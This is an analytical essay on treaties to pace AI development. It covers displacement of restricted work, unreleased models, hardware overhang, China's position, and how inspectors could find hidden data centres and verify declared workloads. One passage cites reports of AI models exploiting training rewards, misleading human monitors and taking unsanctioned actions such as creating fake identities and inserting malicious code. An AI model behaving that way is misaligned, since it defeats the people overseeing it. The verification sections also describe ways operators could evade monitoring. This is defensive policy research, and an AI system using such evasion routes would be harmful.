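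Rented computing is already difficult to control. ChinaTalk names remote access and smuggling as the two largest uncertainties in its estimate of China's compute. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies based in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. The same day, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories included Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, which control crucial steps in chipmaking.

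Amodei's plan is for democracies to coordinate first. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that such a coalition can ration chips but cannot inspect Chinese laboratories. Verification requires access to the places where the risks are, and these are often outside the coalition. Countries that had no part in writing the rules also have less reason to accept them.

The MIRI team would deal with emigration by imposing duties not to assist banned research, which would still apply to people and organisations that moved abroad. Citizens of member states would break the law if they funded, hosted, taught, published or equipped such research anywhere in the world, and those who went abroad to do it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

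These duties would have little effect on researchers who already live outside the coalition. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them stay there to work. If China joined, the chip controls would reinforce the duties, because a researcher who moved to a country with few chips could not do much frontier work there.

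The coalition would also offer its members supervised access to the monitored clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help for poorer countries. Countries outside the coalition would face import bans on their AI services. Access to the clusters should appeal to a country that wants AI for medicine or business. It is much less attractive to a government that wants a military advantage, or that does not trust Washington and Beijing to run the clusters. The withdrawal rule would require a departing member to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, but a state that left in order to race would have no reason to cooperate.

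### Small states and criminal groups

Some critics expect someone to do the restricted work whatever the large powers agree. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues a version of this from the history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. The treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan, and the article credits American protection, more than any treaty, with keeping most US allies from building nuclear weapons.

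Only four countries have become nuclear powers in over half a century, and the MIRI draft relies on withholding chips and threatening violators as well as on promises. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can punish or sabotage a forbidden programme. But it believes that a single superintelligence project could kill everyone. By that standard, the agreement would fail completely if one country finished a forbidden programme, as North Korea did, however well the agreement worked elsewhere.

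How soon a small actor could become that dangerous depends on compute. Cost alone would not stop one from breaking a strict rule. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 320 would cost $10 million. Running at half speed, they would pass the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, but that ceiling is only a quarter of the compute DeepSeek-R1 took. The same chips would need about 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a scale that most 2026 Claude models did not reach. So a criminal group or a small state could violate the agreement long before it could overtake anyone.

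Its position would improve as algorithms became more efficient. If their efficiency kept tripling every year, after a little over four years those ten weeks of computing would achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The objection is therefore fairly weak at the start of a halt but strengthens as the halt continues, unless the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

### Work the rules permit

Every company under a cap would have a motive to get more out of smaller runs or to keep training its existing models. The rules would allow this work, so companies would not need to hide it or find a new site.

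Much of AI development now happens after pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A cap that counted only pretraining would miss that compute. Distillation can also improve a small model cheaply. When DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

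Distillation mainly lets a weaker model catch up with a stronger one, so under a halt it would spread existing abilities more than create new ones. Reinforcement learning can advance the frontier, but it takes a lot of compute, so a limit on total compute would restrain it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. The group lists how much progress would slow if an agreement restricted only large experiments among the questions that need more research. This question matters a great deal because companies could run small experiments openly and legally under such an agreement.

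Some dangerous models are so small that no compute threshold would apply to them. In 2022, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, researchers repurposed a commercial drug-discovery model with fewer than 100 million weights, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours on a desktop computer. Criminals could get a model like this, or an adapted copy of a published general model, far more easily than they could carry out a frontier training run. Such work was possible before any pacing agreement and would remain possible afterwards, so it counts as displacement only if the agreement leads more people to do it.

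### Unreleased models and military programmes

A company can keep developing and using a model without releasing it to the public. It has a strong motive to do this when the model is too risky to sell but useful for research, because it avoids the risk of public misuse and can still use the model to help build the next one.

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The same month Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely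 trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. A count of public releases would have missed Model 2, although it was contributing to further development.

The issue became more prominent in November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two separate debates from that reporting, one over whether the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use only and the other over whether they should train new ones at all. Only a halt to training would necessarily slow development. According to the same reporting, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with help from an unreleased Claude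 model, and a withheld OpenAI model contributed to proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to the reporters that internal use is not inherently safe either. The sources' concerns included models exploiting the rewards used in training and giving human monitors misleading explanations. Models can also affect the outside world during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

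An agreement that applied only to released models would therefore push companies to do more of their work on models they don't release. An agreement that limited training and research would cover that work too. Companies also have a reason to release some models, since the sales help pay for chips. And their secrets are hard to keep, as the number of people who spoke to Axios suggests.

Military programmes depend less on customers, keep their work much more secret, and have a steady source of demand. When the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That episode concerned the use of existing models, but it illustrates how quickly a military customer can replace a supplier that refuses. An agreement that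 bound every supplier would remove this option, unless it exempted military work.

Armed forces would still need chips. *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) describes about 500 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products. Many were for a single server with eight chips, or for rented computing. Analysts warn that this much computing is enough to adapt a published model for cyber operations or weapons research, but it is far too little to train a frontier model. A government could use a military exemption to cover a much larger site. The AI Futures Project has not settled how an agreement should treat military AI. Banning AI superweapons could reward a state that built them in secret, but allowing them could start an arms race.

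### Idle hardware and the "dry tinder" objection

An agreement can also postpone dangerous work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the hardware Plan A allows to accumulate would enable a much faster race if the agreement collapsed. A leakage rate measured while the agreement lasted would not include this work, because it would happen afterwards.

Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI improves AI, about five times as fast. The hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and the ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it 5⁴, or about 600 times as fast. Progress that would take a year with 2030's compute would take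 two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Banned algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies would have to publish their discoveries, and member states would decide which were too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. More and more companies and countries would have enough hardware to do this. A government that feared a rival was about to break the agreement might then break it first.

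The figure for 2040 is probably too high because some experiments take time however many chips are available, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The effect of compute on speed is also uncertain. If the AI Futures Project's range of a 3.5 to 8 times speedup for each tenfold increase in compute held throughout, the ten-thousandfold increase would make progress between 150 and about 4,000 times as fast. But even at 150 times, a year's progress would take about two and a half days, so the objection does not depend on the exact number.

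Plan A anticipates the problem and proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other power to keep running. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the exposed data centres and fall back on smaller reserves of hardware, roughly preserving the balance of power from before the deal.

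Davidson doubts that this would work. It might take days to detect a violation, by which time the defector could have copied its model weights elsewhere or prepared to defend its data centres. He worries most that the other side would choose not to retaliate. If the United States cheated, China could retaliate only by accepting the loss of both countries' data centres. Preventing a quick recovery would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. Retaliating would not even improve China's chances in the race, since its compute relative to America's would fall from about 1:2 to 1:10.

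*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra compute from hardware growth could easily create more risk than having no slowdown at all, so its author considers it important to prepare to destroy that compute. The author still defends hardware growth because guards can watch chips, while algorithms leak to hidden projects. Plentiful hardware also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. The author estimates a risk of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the deal, and cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

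That second number seems to strengthen Davidson's case, because a plan that is as likely as not to fail within a decade should leave the world in a tolerable position when it does. Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of freezing hardware at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. But better algorithms would help hidden projects, so this approach reduces the risk from later years while increasing the risk from undeclared sites. The AI Futures Project is open to a version of Plan A that limits compute, and notes that this version would be easier to enforce.

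### Whether an American slowdown would hand the work to China

If the United States slows down alone, China is the largest place restricted work could go. It has skilled researchers, its own chips and a government that rejects the case for pacing AI development. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argues in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

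ChinaTalk nevertheless concludes that an American slowdown would slow China too. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind now, based mainly on Epoch AI's comparison of public release dates, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. The second estimate builds on IFP's, which is that America's 16-fold advantage in compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculated from scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation lets China recover about 6.5 of those months.

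ChinaTalk instead uses the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. The term covers distillation and other ways of learning from American work, including stealing secrets.

The article considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit American compute, which would shrink the American lead, but by less than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, halving America's compute would shorten that lead by only about three months. The second is to hold finished models back for longer. If American companies did so for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk notes that this is not pacing, since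 American companies would keep improving their models internally.

These estimates are uncertain, partly because compute is hard to convert into months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth roughly 14 to 29 months instead of 13. ChinaTalk's headline figures also leave out two adjustments its author favours. He would add two months to the present gap, because American companies hold models back for longer before release, and he suspects that drafting is worth more than IFP's 6.5 months. Together, these changes would put an unaided China more than 15 months behind. Hindustan Times gives a smaller present gap of three to six months, which one expert thinks could almost double without distillation. The sources agree that drafting matters but differ on how much.

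Chinese companies may also become less able to keep up by distilling American models. Anthropic reports that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind, but its progress will depend less on America's, so a later American slowdown would restrain it less. Some Chinese companies already want to rely less on American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, partly because he thought imitation could close the gap but would rarely help a company overtake its rivals.

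The length of an American slowdown matters more than any of these corrections. If American companies stopped improving their models and Chinese companies kept up their present pace, China would catch up in about seven months, assuming its progress did not depend on America's. If ChinaTalk is right about drafting, it would take 13 or 14 months. If American companies continued at half speed, it would take about 14 months without drafting and 27 with it. Drafting roughly doubles the time available, but that is still too little to support a unilateral halt of many years.

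American companies could also lose their lead without displacing work to China, since only what Chinese companies did beyond their existing plans would count as leakage. Chinese companies might gain customers, investment or returning researchers, but they could not quickly absorb most of the American work. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. ChinaTalk expects that revenue lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

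Beijing can also slow its own companies when it sees a reason to. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out rules for generative AI. Regulators were mostly concerned about political content, so the episode is stronger evidence that Beijing can slow its companies than that it is willing to slow frontier AI development. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. On the estimates above, Washington would have between several months and a little over two years to obtain China's agreement, depending on how much American companies had slowed.

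## Finding computing sites that nobody has declared

The chance of finding an undeclared computing site depends mostly on its size. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is very hard to hide, while one with 100 looks like an ordinary commercial building. Some proposed agreements can tolerate such small sites because 100 chips would take centuries to exceed their limits on training, but the same chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit in less than eight months.

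### The inspectors' three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to be used to break the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to check the chips they already monitor, track new chips to monitored sites and find older chips that nobody has declared.

Inspectors have crude backup measures for chips they know about. They can have a monitored data centre's power cut if they cannot tell what it is doing, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make new chips if inspectors cannot track where those chips go. Both measures work however small the forbidden project is. A stricter threshold makes monitoring more expensive because more owners have enough chips to break the rules, but inspectors still check each chip individually.

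A secret chip factory would undermine this, but Koopmanschap and Barten think it is infeasible today to build one for frontier AI chips. A secret factory would be easier to build if simpler chips were enough for dangerous work, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

Inspectors have no such fallback for chips they do not know about. Better algorithms, faster chips and better ways of training over slow connections all shrink the cluster needed for a violation. A smaller cluster leaves fewer signs, and more ordinary buildings resemble its site. But if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to find chips that already existed when the agreement began.

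Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. Stopping chip production, for example, would be technically simple but enormously expensive. They do not examine whether governments would accept such inspections, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They also consider only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in consumer computers.

### Signs of a data centre at different sizes

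Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the clearest outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other signs, rows of backup generators beside the building and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images.

The table shows how a site's outward signs change with its size and how long its chips would take to reach three training limits if they ran at half their top speed.

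| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2 days | 8 months | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 23 days | 6 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 months | 63 years | 630 years |

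A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but needs cooling equipment that is economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out.

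Amazon's standard data centres are an exception to this rule. Epoch AI notes that they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also use large amounts of power around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. Utility records could shorten a list of suspicious buildings, but a building that steadily draws 10 megawatts is not necessarily an AI data centre.

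Both clues are much less useful for a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same chillers as a site of that size, and buildings with central chillers make up 19% of American commercial floor space. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container. It uses air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and about as much power as a mid-sized business.

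The methods also differ in how much cooperation they need. Any country with satellites can photograph another's territory, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its utilities. Sensors that detect vibration or noise must be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country. A government that is hiding a site can refuse every method except satellite photography.

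Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them. They say that if people do try, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They stress that the effect of concealment is very uncertain.

### Clymer's classifier

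The limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the sample contained, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If the classifier found ten out of ten, it could still miss up to about a quarter of such sites in general (at 95% confidence). If it found 100 out of 100, it could miss up to about 3%.

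The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier works well on sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect.

Clymer's result does not include a false-alarm rate either, and inspectors would need one to plan a search. If they scanned a million buildings with a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have to rule out about a thousand false alarms before they could be confident about the real sites. The result is decent evidence that satellites can find large, unconcealed data centres, but it does not establish the limits of what they can find.

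### Records, whistleblowers and intelligence

Searches usually start with more than satellite images. Epoch AI, for example, learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers then looked through satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits often supply the details. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number and power of the generators, the site's address and its owner.

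A secret government site would probably leave no public permits and attract no local press coverage, so inspectors would depend more on people who knew about it. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers, and that interviewing them could reveal undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be most valuable to international inspectors, who otherwise have little access to such information.

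*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on people. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could set them up fairly quickly. But nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The success of interviews depends on how well those people can lie. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but their reports may be hard for third parties to check.

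The chance that someone reports an undeclared site can depend heavily on how many people know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of reporting the site in a given year, the probability of at least one report that year would be 87% for a staff of 200 and 18% for a staff of 20. These numbers are only illustrative, and the true chances could be much lower because a government would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked. But one technician who defected with documents could expose an entire programme.

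Small sites are harder to find through human sources as well as by satellite because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, they employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so their optimism about verification does not cover a site with 100 chips.

### Counting chips as well as buildings

Inspectors can also add up all the chips that factories have sold and trace where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, to particular facilities. The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

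The share with a known location has since risen greatly. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The project started with 13 American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and now includes 96 (Epoch AI, *Data Centers*).

The share roughly tripled as Epoch AI extended its search, so the earlier 15% was low more because the search was incomplete than because data centres are easy to hide. The database still mostly covers the United States and prioritises large sites. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Much of the missing 54% is probably in places it has not yet examined.

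Chips without a known owner are not necessarily hidden. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to a company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all Chinese buyers into one category, so a chip in a well-known Chinese data centre can still lack a named owner. The other 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Some chips have no site to find because they are in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, assuming a three-month delay.

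Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre by compute, which has about 1.1 million. A single site of that size would draw about a gigawatt, so anyone hiding that many chips would almost certainly have to split them among several sites.

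The million is not a firm limit, though, because a chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips but not who uses them, and it leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. A government could also take chips that a company had bought publicly.

Official inspectors could demand sales records from chipmakers and declarations from buyers, so they would have better information than Epoch AI, which relies on company disclosures and outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Full declarations from these five companies would account for more than 14 million H100-equivalents.

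But even a very good count could miss a dangerous amount of computing. An error of 1% in 20.2 million is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 20 sites of 10,000 each, or for more than 12,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit of 16. Inspectors could accept that error under an agreement that covers only very large sites, but under the MIRI draft they would have to keep searching.

### Following chips from the factory

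Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should track chips and their supply chain rather than hope to find secret data centres. They give four reasons:

- Several data centres may be able to work together as one, so finding the largest buildings may not be enough.
- Secret data centres may be difficult to detect.
- Chips are more closely connected to the activity that an agreement restricts.
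- The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

Tracking would begin with a count of existing chips. Owners would declare them, and inspectors would visit the data centres, check the numbers and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. From then on, inspectors would record new chips at the factory and follow them to a monitored site. This would need no new technology, but governments would have to give foreign inspectors physical access.

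Later chips could report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer took would show roughly how far away the chip was. Inspectors would need fewer visits, and the owner could keep the exact location private. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues doubt that current AI chips could withstand an attack by a state, so this method probably needs more secure hardware.

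A great advantage of chip tracking is that it is no harder when a building is small. An inspector who follows 1,000 chips from the factory knows about them whether they end up in a huge data centre or a shipping container. The remaining difficulty is mainly chips that were sold before tracking began or that disappear on the way. Chinese-made chips add a political problem, because records from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would not cover them and foreign inspectors would need access to factories inside China too. Koopmanschap and Barten include a rule that any factory that inspectors cannot track must stop production, but the Chinese government would have to agree to it.

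Untracked chips gradually wear out, so the hidden stock should shrink, but better algorithms let the surviving chips achieve more. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about six years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years the same cluster could get an equivalent result in about eight months. An agreement that tracks new chips perfectly but doesn't limit progress in algorithms could therefore still become less secure for some years.

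Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to monitor both chips and data centres, but expect the chips to be the more reliable guide. The two methods complement each other because a count of chips limits how many can be missing in total, and satellites make it risky to put many of the missing ones in one place. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore have a reason to use many small sites.

### Training spread across many small sites

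Many small sites are less dangerous than one large one only if they cannot train a model together. Developers usually train a large model on thousands of chips in one place, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data over very fast connections. In dispersed training, groups of chips in different places each work through part of the training data and combine their results over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with, for example, 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

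Developers have not come close to training a frontier model on decentralised hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used advanced AI chips. The same article cites an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. No government could recruit that many in secret. A state with a hidden stock of specialised chips is the more serious possibility, because it would need far fewer machines.

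The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s originally applied only to computing power. The draft counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them or worked on the same task. It therefore already prohibited dispersed training, but the rule was hard to enforce because inspectors who found one small site might see nothing wrong with it.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the institute's April change to the registration threshold. A cluster must now be registered if it exceeds either the computing power of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Large models need a lot of memory during training, and the new limit reduces the number of chips that an unregistered site may hold. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model across unregistered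 sites, and that such training now requires five times as many sites.

These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger training runs that nobody has tried. The cost could be quite different if dispersed training improves faster than modeled. A determined government could probably pay twice as much, so the larger number of sites seems more important.

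MIRI concludes that a frontier-scale operation is highly unlikely to stay secret. It expects one to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians to set up and maintain the equipment, and it thinks nobody could guarantee that none of the technicians would report the operation. The draft offers whistleblowers rewards and protection. It also allows challenge inspections, and evidence found at one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

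That conclusion is plausible for a frontier-scale model, mainly because of the number of people involved. The chip count alone would not rule the operation out, since 20,000 sites with an assumed ten H100-equivalents each would need 200,000 in total, which is within an accounting error of 1%. A run just above the MIRI draft's ceiling would need far fewer sites and technicians, so a whistleblower would be less likely, but the resulting model would be much weaker than those at the frontier.

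## Checking declared sites and researchers

The owner of a site that inspectors know about can still break the rules. For example, the owner may report that 10,000 chips spent the week answering customers' questions when a tenth of them were training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues divide checking such a site into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the reported work took place as described and followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else.

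Visiting inspectors can count the chips and examine the cables, but they cannot see what the chips are calculating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the available methods, rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Technical checks would have to cover the time between visits.

### Checking a declared workload

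Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a monitoring system for rival states that they could add to existing data centres. It would work as follows:

1. Devices attached to the network cables, called network taps, copy the data that the servers exchange.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors receive the signed hashes, while the operator of the data centre keeps the records themselves.
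3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records into a sealed computer system with no outside connection.
4. This system checks the records against their hashes, runs the same work again and compares the results.
5. It gives the inspectors an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the work was permitted.

The operator cannot secretly alter the traffic record later, because an altered record would no longer match its hash. But the hashes cover only traffic that the taps capture. An operator could add a cable that bypasses them, so the design also needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections of the wiring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's traffic, but this too is a schematic design. Baker and colleagues say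 that engineers still have to build or find the taps, as well as a reliable way to tell from the traffic that a cluster ran only the work its operator claimed.

Re-running a workload can establish that a particular model and data produced the recorded results. Inspectors need to re-run only a small sample. If they re-ran one workload in 1,000 and a hidden project had falsified 5,000 records, they would have a 99.3% chance of picking at least one false record. With 500 false records, the chance would be 39%. Cankaya points out that inspectors need to catch a state only once, so a state that wants to cheat in secret has to succeed every time.

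However, the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different chips, so the comparison has to allow some variation, which an operator might exploit. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could design code and data to fool a partial re-run, and they consider tests for this an open research problem. Even a perfect match confirms only what the operator declared. If the declared work took 60% of the chips' capacity, inspectors would still need to know what happened to the other 40%.

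Measurements of electricity use could help answer that question. A sensor on the power supply sits outside the chip, so the operator's software cannot change its readings. But chips use different amounts of energy for different kinds of calculation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power measurements alone leave considerable room for undeclared work, and that inspectors can reduce this room by re-running the declared work.

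Electrical measurements look better at identifying the type of work than at measuring its amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe to record the supply current of one Nvidia H200 chip for 23 hours, then fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) to flag anything else. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

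One alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips with a probe each would raise more than 1,100 alarms an hour. The test also used a very small model (168 million weights) and an operator who did not adapt the disguises to the detector. Kimpson found that the monitor's reliability depends entirely on the reference recording of permitted work. A recording that leaves out a kind of permitted work causes constant alarms, so inspectors notice the mistake. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test the monitor with a known example of training, but this does not expose every such failure.

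An agreement could make forbidden training impractical instead of relying on detection. Scher and Thiergart suggested that network equipment could limit how much data passes between groups of chips. Inference can run within a much smaller group than training a large model can, so a suitable limit would severely slow such training but barely affect inference. Inspectors would only have to check the equipment and the cables, so they would learn little about the operator's business.

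This limit would not stop anyone from training a small model within one group. It would block legal training runs unless inspectors made exceptions, and it would have to become stricter as developers learned to train over slower connections. It requires no changes to the chips, but it remains a proposal.

Chips could also log their own activity. Baker and colleagues describe security features that would make them do this, and some versions of these features are already common. The features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But the United States and China would each have to trust logs from the other's chips, and older chips without secure features might need replacing.

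### How soon the checks could be ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. The technical layers are features built into chips, network taps, and sensors combined with re-running. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

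The layers may also be less independent than they look. Taps and sensors both need physical protection, and inspectors would analyse their output on small trusted clusters. Someone who compromised the guards or those clusters might defeat two layers at once.

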